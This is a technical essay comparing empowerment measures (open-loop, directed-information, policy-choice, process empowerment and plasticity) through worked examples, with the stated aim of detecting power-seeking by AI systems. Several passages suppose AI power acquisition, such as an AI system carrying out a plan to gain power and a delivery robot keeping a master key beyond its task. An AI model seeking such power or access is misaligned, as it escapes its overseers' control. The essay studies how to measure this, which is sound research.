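Shannon proved that feedback doesn't raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, one in which each output depends only on the current input. The lamp switch that does the opposite 10% of the time is an example. Knowing that one press failed doesn't help the agent predict whether the next will, so the capacity is 0.53 bits per press with or without feedback. Asnani, Permuter and Weissman (2010), in *To Feed or Not to Feed Back*, note that feedback still allows simpler codes and better reliability on such a channel.

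Feedback can raise the capacity when the channel has memory, as most environments do. Even the lamp switch has memory if the agent can leave the lamp alone. An agent that wants the lamp on can press once, look, and press again only if the lamp is off, which succeeds 99% of the time. Pressing twice without looking succeeds only 90% of the time, because the second press may undo the first.

The standard example in information theory is the trapdoor channel, which David Blackwell introduced in 1961. A box contains a ball marked 0 or 1. The sender drops in another marked ball, and one of the two falls out at random while the other stays for the next round. A sender who sees what falls out always knows which ball is left and can use that to choose the next one, while a sender who cannot see soon loses track of what is in the box.

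*Capacity of the Trapdoor Channel with Feedback* proves that the capacity with feedback is the base-2 logarithm of the golden ratio, about 0.694 bits per use. Without feedback, it lies between 0.572 and 0.585 bits, according to *Computable Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Finite-State Channels* (2019), so feedback adds at least 0.109 bits, or nearly a fifth. But *Capacity of Finite-State Channels with Delayed Feedback* (2023) shows that if the sender sees each output one round late, the capacity drops to 0.585 bits, and almost all of the gain disappears.

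Feedback helps only if the agent learns something during the sequence that it could not have predicted and that changes what its later actions do. Memory alone is not enough. A maze with fixed walls has memory, since the agent's position carries over from one step to the next, but an agent that knows the maze and its starting cell can predict everything it will observe, so feedback adds nothing.

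Salge and colleagues' guess that feedback would seldom matter is easier to understand given that many early experiments took place in deterministic grids. The guess looks less safe for a language model administering an unfamiliar computer, because the model has to list the files before it knows which ones it could change.

### The gust on the bridge

Suppose an agent steps onto a narrow bridge. A gust then comes from the left or the right with equal probability. The agent sees which and has to lean left or right, and leaning the wrong way is fatal. If it survives, it enters whichever it chooses of four rooms beyond the bridge. The five possible final states are death and the four rooms. The trajectory also includes the direction of the gust and whether the agent survived it.

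If the agent fixes its actions in advance, it survives half the time whichever way it leans. This is equivalent to the earlier corridor example with four doors that open half the time, so the open-loop empowerment to the final state is ½·log₂ 4 = 1 bit.

The figure for the whole trajectory is higher even though the agent still cannot react. Anyone who knows where the gust came from and whether the agent survived can deduce which way the agent leaned, which gives 1 bit if it leans each way equally often. The choice of room adds 2 bits when the agent survives, which happens half the time, so it adds 1 bit on average and brings the total to 2 bits.

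With feedback, the agent can follow any of five rules. It can lean the wrong way, or it can lean the right way and then enter one of four rooms. Each rule always leads to its own final state, wherever the gust comes from, so the empowerment to the final state is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

For the whole trajectory, Massey's sum has three terms. Suppose the agent uses the five rules equally often.

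1. The agent's first step has no effect on the gust, so the first term is 0.
2. Given the direction of the gust, the agent survives four times in five by its own choice. This term is h(0.2), or about 0.72 bits.
3. In those four-fifths of cases it chooses among four rooms, which adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 bits.

The total is again 2.32 bits. No policy can do better, because once the gust has come, only five things can happen.

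| | Final state only | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Actions fixed in advance | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Actions can respond to the gust | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

The ordinary mutual information between this reactive agent's actions and its observations is about 2.60 bits. The extra 0.28 bits, which the conservation law separates out, are the gust's influence on how the agent leans.

### Separating feedback from the target

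Capdepuy's trajectory measure differs from the 2005 measure in that it lets the agent react and extends the target from the final state to everything observed on the way. In the gust example, the score rises from 1 bit to 2.32, but how much of that increase is due to feedback depends on the target. Feedback adds 1.32 bits if the target is the final state, but only 0.32 if it is the whole trajectory.

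The trajectory measure gives the blind agent a high score because it counts any action that someone could later deduce from the record, including which way the agent leaned, even though that deduction does not help the agent survive. An agent that sees the gust, always leans the correct way and then picks one of the four rooms at random also has 2 bits of influence. The trajectory measure therefore gives the same score to a blind agent that dies half the time and a sighted one that never dies.

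The lamp switch whose wiring depends on a coin toss is a still clearer case. An agent that presses before it sees the indicator light has 0 bits of influence over the lamp. But if the trajectory includes both the indicator and the lamp, the agent's press can be inferred from the two together, so the same blind agent gets 1 bit. Looking first cannot raise this score. The trajectory measure therefore fails the feedback test, because it gives the same score to agents that can and cannot react. Measuring their influence over the lamp alone does distinguish them.

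Empowerment depends on whether the target is the final state or the whole trajectory, even where feedback is useless. From the centre of the nine-cell grid, the robot can reach all nine cells in two steps, by 21 distinguishable routes. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits to the final state and log₂ 21 ≈ 4.39 bits to the whole trajectory, with or without feedback.

At four steps, every cell except the off switch has the same final-state empowerment, but the trajectory measure, which counts routes, still distinguishes them, with 285 routes from the centre (8.15 bits) and 157 from the corner opposite the switch (7.29 bits). This is an advantage because the measure might still detect an AI system's gains after the system can reach everything. But many of the extra bits would come from different ways of doing the same thing, which would make the relevance test harder to pass.

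The final state is the better target for asking what an agent could bring about by a certain date, and the trajectory is better for asking what harm it could do on the way. *Process empowerment*, a closed-loop measure from 2025, treats the intermediate observations in a third way.

### Empowerment and plasticity

Massey's formula compares sequences of equal length that both start at the first step. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, wanted to measure, for example, how an agent's actions in one week affect what it observes in the next. Their generalised directed information, from actions a to b to observations c to d, is

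I(Aₐ…A_b → O_c…O_d) = Σ I(Aₐ…A_min(b,i); Oᵢ | A₁…Aₐ₋₁, O₁…Oᵢ₋₁), summed over i from max(a, c) to d

Each term still uses only actions taken by step i. It also holds fixed whatever the agent did before the window opened. Otherwise, an earlier action that caused both a later action and a later observation could make the two look connected. When both windows run from 1 to n, the formula reduces to Massey's.

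Abel and colleagues use the same quantity with the direction reversed to define plasticity, the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. An agent that always does the same thing has no plasticity. Since one side's actions are the other side's observations, the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, Alice's empowerment over Bob is Bob's plasticity.

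The conservation law then limits the two together. Over the same n steps, for a particular agent in a particular environment,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n × the smaller of log₂|A| and log₂|O|

where |O| is the number of possible observations. The sum equals the mutual information between actions and observations, which cannot exceed the entropy of either. The paper prints the length of a window as b − a, where an inclusive window has b − a + 1 steps. Taken literally, this would set the limit for a single step at zero, although one press of a working switch carries 1 bit.

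They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss determines the light, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can learn nothing new from the light. The rooms between have intermediate degrees of control.

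The bound behind this tension applies to what an agent actually does, not to the most it could do, a distinction that Abel and colleagues take from Capdepuy. Suppose an agent on the bridge always leans the right way and always enters the third room. Its empowerment is 0 bits, because its actions follow entirely from its observations and so add nothing to a prediction based on them. Its plasticity is 1 bit, because the gust determines how it leans. Yet it gets the outcome it aims for every time, and the most empowerment it could exercise is still 2.32 bits.

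The same problem affects Abel and colleagues' suggestion that agents are exactly the systems for which both quantities are above zero. If one computes empowerment for the system's actual policy, a chess program that always plays the move it rates highest would not qualify as an agent. For the same reason, an AI system that reliably carried out a plan to gain power could score zero.

Lucas and Precup (2026) give an example of such a zero in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*. They tested a method for finding policies with high plasticity in a world with two states and two actions, and it produced a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. But the policy was deterministic, and any deterministic policy based on the observed state has zero empowerment in this sense, so the result does not show that the agent lacked control. Their larger grid world provides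 better evidence. There, the agent could cross a bridge either to a room where it moved freely or to one where every action sent it to a random cell, and it went to the random room.

Abel and colleagues also claim that their definition reduces to both earlier versions of empowerment. This is correct for Capdepuy's trajectory measure, but for the 2005 measure it is true over a single step and not in general. They write the 2005 measure with only the last observation, Oₙ, but their proof derives the mutual information between the actions and all n observations. In the bridge example, the 2005 measure gives 1 bit, while theirs, restricted to agents that cannot react, gives 2 bits.

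Narrowing the observation window to the last step doesn't make the claim true, because the formula still conditions on the earlier observations. In the example of the lamp switch and its indicator light, the narrowed version gives a blind agent 1 bit of influence over the lamp, while the 2005 measure gives 0.

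## Two other closed-loop measures: choosing a policy and process empowerment

The narrowed formula goes wrong because it conditions on what the agent saw along the way. One can avoid this by treating the agent's whole policy as the input. Before it starts, the agent picks a policy from some set, and from then on it reacts to events exactly as that policy prescribes. If somebody who sees only the final state can tell which policy the agent picked, the choice made a difference. Policy-choice empowerment is therefore

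E(s₀) = max I(Ω; S_f | s₀), over all sets of policies and all ways of choosing among them

Ω is the chosen policy and S_f is the state in which it ends. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) proposed measuring empowerment this way in *Variational Intrinsic Control*. They call the policies options, and each option includes a rule for stopping, so options can differ in length.

With the lamp switch whose wiring depends on a coin toss, the agent can choose "look, then turn the lamp on" or "look, then turn the lamp off". Both always succeed, so the lamp's state shows which policy the agent chose, and the score is 1 bit. An agent that can't look has no policy that makes either outcome more likely, so it scores 0. The measure therefore passes the feedback test. It also passes the null test, because if actions have no effect, every policy gives the same outcome probabilities.

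Mutual information equals H(S_f) − H(S_f | Ω), so a high score requires that the policies lead to many different final states and that each policy leads reliably to its own state. As with action sequences, policies that end in the same place count only once.

### A gridworld where the measures disagree

Gregor and colleagues built a gridworld in which open-loop and policy-choice empowerment favour opposite places. A corridor leads from the top-left corner into an open square, where two kinds of cell alternate as on a chessboard. Only left and right are safe on one kind, and only up and down on the other. An unsafe action sends the agent back to the corner, where it stays stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was, so an agent that acts without checking where it is soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on and eventually picks an unsafe action.

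They computed the exact open-loop empowerment of every cell for horizons of one to six steps. It was highest in the corridor, while inside the square it was low and fell as the horizon grew. An agent that moved to increase this measure would stay in the corridor and avoid the square. Agents they trained to react to their surroundings learned separate policies for reaching different parts of the square.

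Simplified arithmetic shows why the two measures differ. Suppose that on an infinite grid, each step taken blind ends in a reset half the time and otherwise goes as intended, while looking before each step prevents all resets. An agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. The blind agent's situation matches the corridor of doors, with one door per reachable cell and a probability of ½ⁿ that the doors open.

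| Steps | Open-loop empowerment | Policy-choice empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 5 | 0.19 bits | 5.93 bits |
| 10 | 0.01 bits | 7.79 bits |

The number of cells an agent can reach grows quadratically with the length of its options. Closed-loop empowerment is the logarithm of that number, so it gains about 2 bits each time the length doubles. Gregor and colleagues loosely describe empowerment itself as growing quadratically. They infer this growth from the layout of the world and don't measure it there.

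They did measure both kinds of agent in ordinary grids where the environment pushes the agent in a random direction after each step. They report the results as an effective number of reachable states. On an open 10-by-10 grid, doubling the option length from 10 to 20 steps raised the open-loop figure from 3.7 states to 4.1, and the closed-loop figure from 12.6 to 15.1. In their largest world, four rooms on a 25-by-25 grid, the open-loop figure was 4.7 states (about 2.2 bits) and the closed-loop figure was 45.9 (about 5.5 bits).

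In the chessboard world, the open-loop measure scores the corridor higher than the open square, although the open square gives a competent agent the most freedom.

### Learning which policies are distinguishable

Searching all policies is infeasible except in very small worlds, so Gregor and colleagues train a limited set of policies together with a guesser, a program that predicts from the final state which policy the agent followed. Their simpler algorithm works as follows.

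1. Pick an option Ω with probability p(Ω), for example one of 30 with equal probability.
2. Follow its policy until it stops in some state S_f.
3. Ask the guesser for q(Ω | S_f), the probability it gives to the option that the agent actually followed.
4. Reward the policy with log q(Ω | S_f) − log p(Ω).
5. Train the policy to earn more reward and the guesser to guess better, and repeat.

If the guesser is certain and right, the reward is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. If the final state fits three of the options equally well, the reward is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Policies therefore get a higher reward by ending in states that the others rarely reach. The average reward can't exceed the true mutual information, since a poor guesser only lowers the reward.

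The result is a lower bound, and it can be far too low. With thirty options, it cannot exceed 4.9 bits, even if the agent could reach a thousand states. The method also explores badly. When the agent reaches a new state, the guesser has not yet learned which option leads there, so the agent gets little reward and tends not to return. Gregor and colleagues found that this version worked with simple function approximators but failed with neural networks unless they trained the policy and the reward in alternation. An agent may therefore score low because training failed to find policies, even if it has a lot of influence.

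With learning, the set of options consists of things the agent knows how to do. They regard this as an advantage, arguing that a possibility is no use to an agent that cannot learn to exploit it. The definition, however, takes the maximum over all policies, including one that types the correct password on the first attempt, whether or not the agent has any way of finding that policy.

### The same capacity in two forms

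If the outcome is the whole trajectory, policy-choice empowerment equals Capdepuy's closed-loop empowerment. This follows from Tatikonda and Mitter's result that one can maximise directed information instead of searching over complete rules for reacting.

They first argue that an agent that makes random choices as it goes could make them all before it starts. For each history it might meet, it draws an action with the probabilities its policy assigns, and records the results as a fixed rule. This leaves the probabilities of its behaviour unchanged, so every randomising policy corresponds to a probability distribution over fixed rules. They also prove that, for any such distribution, the mutual information between the rule and the full sequence of observations equals the directed information from actions to observations. The two maxima are therefore equal.

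The equality is guaranteed only when the outcome is the whole sequence of observations. If the outcome is only the final state, policy-choice empowerment can be lower but never higher, because the final state is part of the trajectory. The two are still equal on the bridge with the gust, but they differ for the robot on nine cells, which can reach the same cell by several routes.

Policy-choice empowerment also avoids the error of crediting a blind agent with control of the lamp. The agent picks its rule before the coin falls, and the rule already accounts for all the effects of looking, so the formula doesn't need to include the coin.

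### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, also keep the final state as the target, but they use a different input. The agent takes actions A₀ to A_T, observes S₁ to S_T along the way, and ends in S_T+1. Process empowerment is

E(s₀) = max I(S_T+1; S₁…S_T, A₀…A_T | s₀), over all policies

Each action may depend on everything the agent has done and observed so far. They present this as measuring control by the choice of whole policies, although the input in the formula is the history, not the policy, and a history includes both events the agent chose and events it did not. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also treats it as a measure of control by policy choice, and so groups it with the measure of Gregor and colleagues.

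If the agent observes the full state, its last observation and last action tell everything that the earlier history could tell about the final state. The objective then reduces to

I = H(S_T+1) − H(S_T+1 | S_T, A_T)

Process empowerment is the variety of the final states minus the randomness of the last step alone. Randomness from the earlier steps stays in the score. In a deterministic world no step is random, so process empowerment equals open-loop empowerment, as Tiomkin and colleagues point out.

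To compute the measure, they extended the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm to a policy with many steps. They call the result the alternating Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

1. For every step and every history that could precede it, start with arbitrary probabilities for the agent's actions.
2. Using a model of the environment, work out the probability of each complete history and of each final state that can follow it.
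3. Apply Bayes' rule to get the reverse probabilities, which say how likely each history is once one knows the final state.
4. For each partial history and each next action, add a term for the future and a term for the past. The future term is how much the rest of the history will tell about the final state. The past term is the average logarithm of the reverse probability of everything up to and including that action, so it is high if the final state will make those events easy to reconstruct.
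5. Give each action a probability proportional to the exponential of the sum.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the probabilities settle.

The probabilities for different steps can be updated in any order, or all at once on a parallel computer. But the number of histories still grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four actions and four possible results of each, each extra step multiplies the number of histories by 16, but the number of fixed action sequences by only 4.

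Ease of computation does not set process empowerment apart from Capdepuy's measure. Naiss and Permuter (2010), in *Extension of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm for maximizing directed information*, had already adapted the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to directed information. Their version works backwards from the last step and produces upper and lower bounds that converge on the answer.

### A bridge, a hallway and a racetrack

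Tiomkin and colleagues compared process empowerment with open-loop empowerment in three small worlds. In the Windy Bridge, a three-cell bridge with deadly water on both sides joins a narrow strip on the left to a large open area on the right. The agent can move in four directions, but at each step the wind may carry it to a random neighbouring cell instead, with probability α.

At α = 0.3, open-loop empowerment falls as the agent moves onto the bridge and recovers only beyond the middle, so an agent that always moved towards higher values would stay on the left. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge, so an agent following it would cross. Process empowerment averaged 2.49 nats (about 3.6 bits) over all cells. Without wind, the two measures were equal. As the wind grew stronger, both fell and the gap between them widened.

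In the other two worlds, the agent combines empowerment with a ready-made plan that ignores some of the difficulties. The agent has a position and a velocity, and its actions change only the velocity. With some probability it takes the action that most increases its empowerment, and otherwise it follows the plan.

In the Hallway, the plan is always to go right, but a horseshoe-shaped obstacle stands in the middle. Without noise, an agent that follows only the plan gets trapped a third of the time, and adding either open-loop or process empowerment steers it round the obstacle. Once the probability of a random move reaches 0.2, process empowerment still steers the agent round the obstacle, but open-loop empowerment no longer does.

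In the Race, the plan drives the agent round a circular track but pushes it off at certain points, which is fatal. When moves were random with probability 0.25, process empowerment still kept the agent circulating, while open-loop empowerment almost completely failed. Tiomkin and colleagues call this effect "empowerment cushioning". They suggest first solving the easy, noiseless version of a problem, then adding empowerment to make the solution robust.

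Their evidence for the hallway and the racetrack consists of plotted paths and maps of empowerment values, not success rates over many runs. Process empowerment also differs from the open-loop measure in two ways. It lets the agent react, and it counts earlier randomness as part of the score, so either difference could explain why the gap widens in stronger wind. The gust example shows that reacting matters on a narrow bridge. Computing policy-choice empowerment for the same worlds would show how much of the gap comes from reacting, but they compare process empowerment only with the open-loop measure.

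### A coin that stays where it falls

A simple world separates the two effects. The agent waits while a coin lands in front of it, then presses one of two buttons, neither of which does anything. The final state is whichever side of the coin landed up.

The agent has no influence, and open-loop empowerment, Capdepuy's measure and policy-choice empowerment are all 0. Process empowerment is 1 bit, because the history includes the observation of the coin, which perfectly predicts the final state, and the final state has an entropy of 1 bit. Process empowerment therefore fails the null test. When actions do nothing, it is the mutual information between the history and the final state, which measures how predictable the world is.

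The icy floor from the first example gives the same kind of result. Suppose each step moves the robot one cell in a random direction, whatever action the robot takes. Two steps from the centre, it is back in the centre with probability 1/4, in each corner with probability 1/8, and in each side cell with probability 1/16. This distribution has an entropy of 3 bits. The last step accounts for 2 of them, so process empowerment is 1 bit even though the robot has no control over where it goes.

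An agent that tried to increase this measure could seek out chance events it can't control. Suppose it must choose between two rooms. In the first, it can switch a lamp on or off, which gives it 1 bit of process empowerment. In the second, its actions do nothing, but soon after it enters, an eight-sided die falls and stays where it lands. Process empowerment on entering the second room is 3 bits, so the agent would go there and give up the only control it had. Once the die has landed, the measure drops to 0, because the result is then part of the starting state.

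### Separating choice from chance

Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, derived an identity that shows where the extra bit comes from. He was studying a second algorithm by Gregor and colleagues, which treats the whole trajectory as the option. The mutual information between a trajectory and its final state splits into a sum over the agent's actions and a sum over chance events. Applied to process empowerment, the split is

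I(S_T+1; history) = Σ I(Aₜ; S_T+1 | everything before Aₜ) + Σ I(Sₜ; S_T+1 | everything before Sₜ)

For the persisting coin, the sum over actions is 0 and the sum over observations is 1 bit. On the bridge, if an agent makes the five outcomes equally likely whichever way the wind blows, all 2.32 bits come from its actions. Capdepuy maximised the sum over actions in his version of closed-loop empowerment for the final state alone.

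Kwon uses the split to examine the algorithm of Gregor and colleagues, which rewards the agent only for the sum over actions. He shows that in a noisy world this sum is less than the full mutual information between trajectory and final state. He treats the difference as a bias that leads training to poor solutions, and he proposes two ways of adding the missing term.

The uncorrected reward seems better for measuring power. One of the worlds that Gregor and colleagues used displays two handwritten digits. The agent's actions raise or lower the value of either digit, and the program then shows a random image of that value. The agent can control 100 combinations of values, and the algorithm's estimate corresponded to 99.5 states, or 6.6 bits. Kwon's full quantity includes the final state in the trajectory, so it would also count which images the program picked. With 60,000 images to draw on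 for each digit, the total would be about 32 bits, most of which would come from the random choice of images.

The sum over actions also differs from policy-choice empowerment. Suppose a signal turns green or red with equal probability. If it turns green, the agent can leave through the left or the right door. If it turns red, the right door is locked and the agent leaves through the left one whatever it does. The final state is the door the agent used.

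- Policy-choice empowerment is 0.32 bits. The agent can aim for the right door, but it gets there only half the time, and leaving by the left door then reveals little about what it was trying to do.
- The largest sum over actions is 0.5 bits, because the agent has a free choice half the time. This measure gives full credit for that choice, as if everybody knew what colour the signal had been.
- Process empowerment is 1 bit. The agent reaches this value by always going right on green, so that the two doors are equally likely. It then follows a fixed rule, the sum over actions is 0, and the entire bit comes from the signal.

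Seeing the signal gives the agent no extra control here, since an agent that tried the right door without seeing it would do equally well. Open-loop empowerment is also 0.32 bits, and only policy-choice empowerment, of the three closed-loop measures, matches it.

### The proposed variant

Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that process empowerment counts the influence of the observed states, including noise from the environment, along with that of the actions. They suggest a purer version that would drop the intermediate observations from inside the logarithm but still let the agent's policy depend on them. They did not adopt it because they had no equally convenient algorithm for it.

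Taken literally, the variant is the mutual information between the agent's actions and the final state, maximised over reactive policies. This quantity gave 9 bits to a robot with a dead button, and it fails in the same way here. An agent can wait for the coin to land, then press the left button for heads and the right for tails. Its actions then match the final state perfectly, so it scores 1 bit even though the buttons do nothing. Removing the observation from the formula does not prevent this, because the agent's action still copies the observation.

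The variant also misses real control, for example with the lamp switch whose wiring depends on a coin toss. If 0 and 1 stand for the two presses and for tails and heads, the lamp comes on only when the press differs from the coin, an operation called XOR ("exclusive or"). An agent that looks at the coin first has complete control of the lamp, but the press alone is a poor predictor of the lamp's state, because the same press turns it on or off depending on the coin. The variant's value is at most about 0.12 bits under any policy.

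If the agent also had two buttons that do nothing, and could press them while it waited for the coin, the variant would rise to the full 1 bit. The agent could press the left button whenever it was going to turn the lamp on and the right button whenever it was going to turn it off, so its actions would reveal the outcome. A measure of influence should not depend on whether the agent can signal its plans.

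One could instead put into the logarithm the probabilities that apply when someone fixes the actions in advance. The persisting coin would then correctly score 0. But the lamp with the visible coin would also score 0, because no press fixed in advance makes the lamp more likely to be on than off, so this repair would fail the feedback test.

### Four worlds compared

In a fourth world, added to the gust, the persisting coin and the XOR lamp, the agent's effect does not last. The agent turns a lamp on or off and sees the result, and then a timer turns the lamp off before the end. In the two worlds with a coin, the agent has no choice of action until the coin has landed. The final state of the XOR world consists only of the lamp. All values below are in bits.

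| Measure | Gust on the bridge | Persisting coin | Action XOR visible coin | Erased effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, final state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open-loop, whole trajectory | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Directed information, whole trajectory (Capdepuy) | 2.32 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum over actions, final state (Capdepuy) | 2.32 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy choice, final state | 2.32 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy choice, whole trajectory | 2.32 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
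| Process empowerment | 2.32 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Variant of process empowerment | 2.32 | 1 | 0.12 | 0 |

All the closed-loop measures give the same result in the gust example, so a bridge experiment is a poor way to choose between them. Tiomkin and colleagues built that kind of world to show the value of feedback. The persisting coin example rules out process empowerment and its variant as measures of influence.

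Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe their measure, the largest directed information to the whole trajectory, as in the spirit of process empowerment. Both measures let the agent react, but they give different values in two of the four worlds. The trajectory measure is 0 for the persisting coin, where process empowerment is 1 bit, and 1 bit for the erased effect, where process empowerment is 0.

Of these measures, policy choice with the final state as the target best captures control over how things end up. It doesn't count the coin's outcome as control, and in the XOR world it gives a higher value to an agent that can look than to a blind one, whereas the trajectory measure gives both 1 bit. As the last column shows, it leaves out temporary control. It wouldn't count an agent's power to cut off a town's electricity for an hour and then restore it, unless the description of the final state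 included the lasting consequences.

Ji and colleagues' definition of policy-choice empowerment partly fills this gap by replacing the fixed horizon with a random stopping time. The observation happens after t steps with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, where γ is the discount rate, so any step could be the one observed. In the world with the erased effect, the lamp shows the agent's choice only at t = 1, which gives a score of γ(1 − γ) bits. That is 0.09 bits when γ is 0.9, and it can never exceed 0.25 bits, even though the agent has complete control over the lamp at t = 1.

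## Having influence, using it and seeking it

Policy-choice empowerment, like every earlier version, does not depend on the policy that the agent actually follows. Capdepuy points out that it reflects only the limits on any policy, which are set by the agent's body and the information it can use. A policy can still change the agent's empowerment by moving it elsewhere. In his line of three cells, an agent that knows where it is has 1 bit of one-step empowerment at either end and 1.58 bits in the middle. Walking to the middle raises the agent's empowerment, but that value is a property of the cell and doesn't measure power-seeking, which is a tendency of the policy.

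### Control held and control exerted

Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker. A hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there is "being in control", because many trails lead down from it. A hiker who chooses a trail and walks down is "actively exerting control", and may have few trails left to choose from at the bottom. They call the first quantity potential empowerment and the second effective empowerment. For a given set of policies, effective empowerment is

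I(Z; S₊ | s₀)

Z is the policy that the agent picks uniformly at random from the set, and S₊ is the state at a random stopping time. The formula contains no maximum, whereas potential empowerment is the largest value that any set of policies could give. Ignoring the random stopping time, if eight trails lead from the peak to eight different valleys and the hiker knows only two of the trails, her effective empowerment is 1 bit and the peak's potential empowerment is 3 bits.

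Abel and colleagues get from one quantity to the other by changing the set of policies they maximize over. If the set includes every policy, the result is potential empowerment. Limits on the agent's body, memory or computing power shrink the set, which can lower the result but never raise it. If the set contains only one policy, the result describes what a particular agent actually does. This definition differs from Ji and colleagues' in how it treats randomness. A hiker who follows a single policy of tossing a coin at every fork has positive empowerment under Abel and colleagues' definition, because her actions add information about where she will be, but none under Ji and colleagues', because she did not choose between policies.

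Ji and colleagues also define a policy whose reward at each step equals the potential empowerment of its current state, so it seeks power by construction. In experiments with simulated robots, they trained one such policy to build up potential empowerment, for example by walking up to a ball, and a set of others that used it up by kicking the ball away. An agent's potential empowerment can therefore fall just when the agent is having the most effect on the world.

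### Zero bits for a determined agent

The agent on the bridge that always entered the third room got what it aimed for every time and had an empowerment of zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that this happens in general. They split the directed information from an agent's actions to the resulting trajectory ξ into two parts:

I(A → ξ) = I(G; ξ) + I(A → ξ | G)

G is the agent's goal, which an observer does not know. The first part of the directed information is what the trajectory reveals about the goal. The second is the influence that the goal does not explain, which comes from randomness in the agent's behaviour. If the agent pursues each goal deterministically, its goal and observations determine its actions, so the second part is zero. If the observer also knows the goal, the first part is zero too, and the agent generates no directed information however much it changes the world.

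For example, an agent in the control room of a dam can set each of ten valves to open or shut, once. The potential empowerment of its position is 10 bits. The directed information it generates depends on how it behaves:

| What the agent does | Reveals about the goal | Unexplained by the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues one known goal with one setting | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Has four equally likely goals, each with its own setting | 2 | 0 | 2 bits |
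| Same, but two of the goals need the same setting | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 bits |
| Has four goals that fix seven valves, and sets the other three at random | 2 | 3 | 5 bits |
| Sets all ten valves at random | 0 | 10 | 10 bits |

An agent that carefully floods the valley is in the first row, and a toddler hitting the controls is in the last. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that pursuing a goal is the opposite of maximising directed information, because it tends to remove the randomness that maximising directed information needs. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, add that a policy aimed at a goal typically has low entropy, or zero if the agent is fully rational, whereas the distribution of actions that attains the capacity usually has high entropy.

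The result is less strange once two meanings of "control" are separated. Empowerment concerns how much variety an agent can create that corresponds to its actions, while engineers often use "control" to mean reducing the uncertainty of an outcome. Capdepuy treats these as two aspects of one process. Suppose a lamp switch does the opposite of what it should a quarter of the time, which gives it a capacity of 0.19 bits. If an agent uses both positions equally, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp. If it always chooses "on", there are 0.81 bits, a reduction equal to the capacity. An agent with a fixed goal uses its capacity to reduce uncertainty in this way. Measuring its effect requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened if it had behaved differently, and somebody has to choose that alternative behaviour.

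### What the world permits, what the agent believes and what it can do

Potential empowerment also depends on which model of the world goes into the formula. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call the result objective empowerment if the formula uses the true probabilities of each outcome, and subjective empowerment if it uses the agent's beliefs. A robot that wrongly believes a button works the lamp has 1 bit of subjective empowerment over the lamp and 0 bits of objective empowerment. If a language model has administrator rights but doesn't know it, its objective empowerment is higher than its subjective empowerment.

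One example is a small maze in which one arm holds cheese and the other an electric shock. Both arrangements are equally likely, and an agent that enters an arm can never leave. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Before it has seen the cue, its one-step subjective empowerment is 1 bit, because going left and going right have the same expected consequences and only visiting the cue differs. Entering an arm reduces its empowerment to 0, while visiting the cue raises it to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

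Somebody who knew where the cheese was would have calculated 1.58 bits from the start, since the three actions lead to three different observations. Visiting the cue changed only what the agent knew. Acquiring information is one of the standard convergent goals, so a measure of power-seeking should register this change, and a measure that assumes full knowledge of the state will not. With a two-step horizon, an agent that can react has 1.58 bits even before it visits the cue, because the score already includes the benefit of looking first and then choosing an arm.

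Wilson and colleagues use "true empowerment" for what the agent can actually do, and say they have no way of computing it. They say it differs from the ideal figure because the agent may have false beliefs and because its preferences may rule out some of its options. In an example they credit to Polani, a footballer could kick the ball anywhere, but in front of an open goal he will only shoot, so his "actual" empowerment is smaller. By this standard, an agent that always wants the cheese has 0 bits of empowerment throughout.

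It seems a mistake to treat preferences as limits on ability if the purpose is to judge how much an agent could do. The footballer could kick the ball out of play if he wanted to. Lack of skill is a better reason to lower the empowerment figure. Abel and colleagues' definition allows one to take the maximum over only the policies the agent can find and carry out. This could approximate true empowerment, but someone would first have to establish which policies those are.

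### A score for seeking

The score below is the author's own construction, and so is the example that goes with it. It compares the expected rise in potential empowerment under the agent's policy π with the expected rise under a baseline policy β:

score = [average E(Sₖ) under π − E(s₀)] − [average E(Sₖ) under β − E(s₀)]

E is the policy-choice version of potential empowerment with the final state as its target, s₀ is the starting state, and Sₖ is the state after k steps. The two E(s₀) terms cancel, so the score is the difference in average empowerment after k steps under the two policies. A deterministic policy can score highly because the score depends on where the policy leads, not on how varied its actions are.

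A delivery robot starts in the hall of an office building. In one move it can stay there or enter one of three open rooms. Another 28 rooms are locked, but a master key in one of the open rooms would let the robot enter any of the 31 rooms from the hall in one move. If the outcome is the robot's location after one move, its potential empowerment in the hall is log₂ 4 = 2 bits without the key and log₂ 32 = 5 bits with it.

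The robot has to deliver a parcel. After ten moves it has done so and is back in the hall, still holding the key. Its score depends on the baseline:

| Baseline policy | Parcel for an open room | Parcel for a locked room |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Wander about, and return with the key one time in four | 2.25 bits | 2.25 bits |
| Deliver the parcel as quickly as possible | 3 bits | 0 bits |
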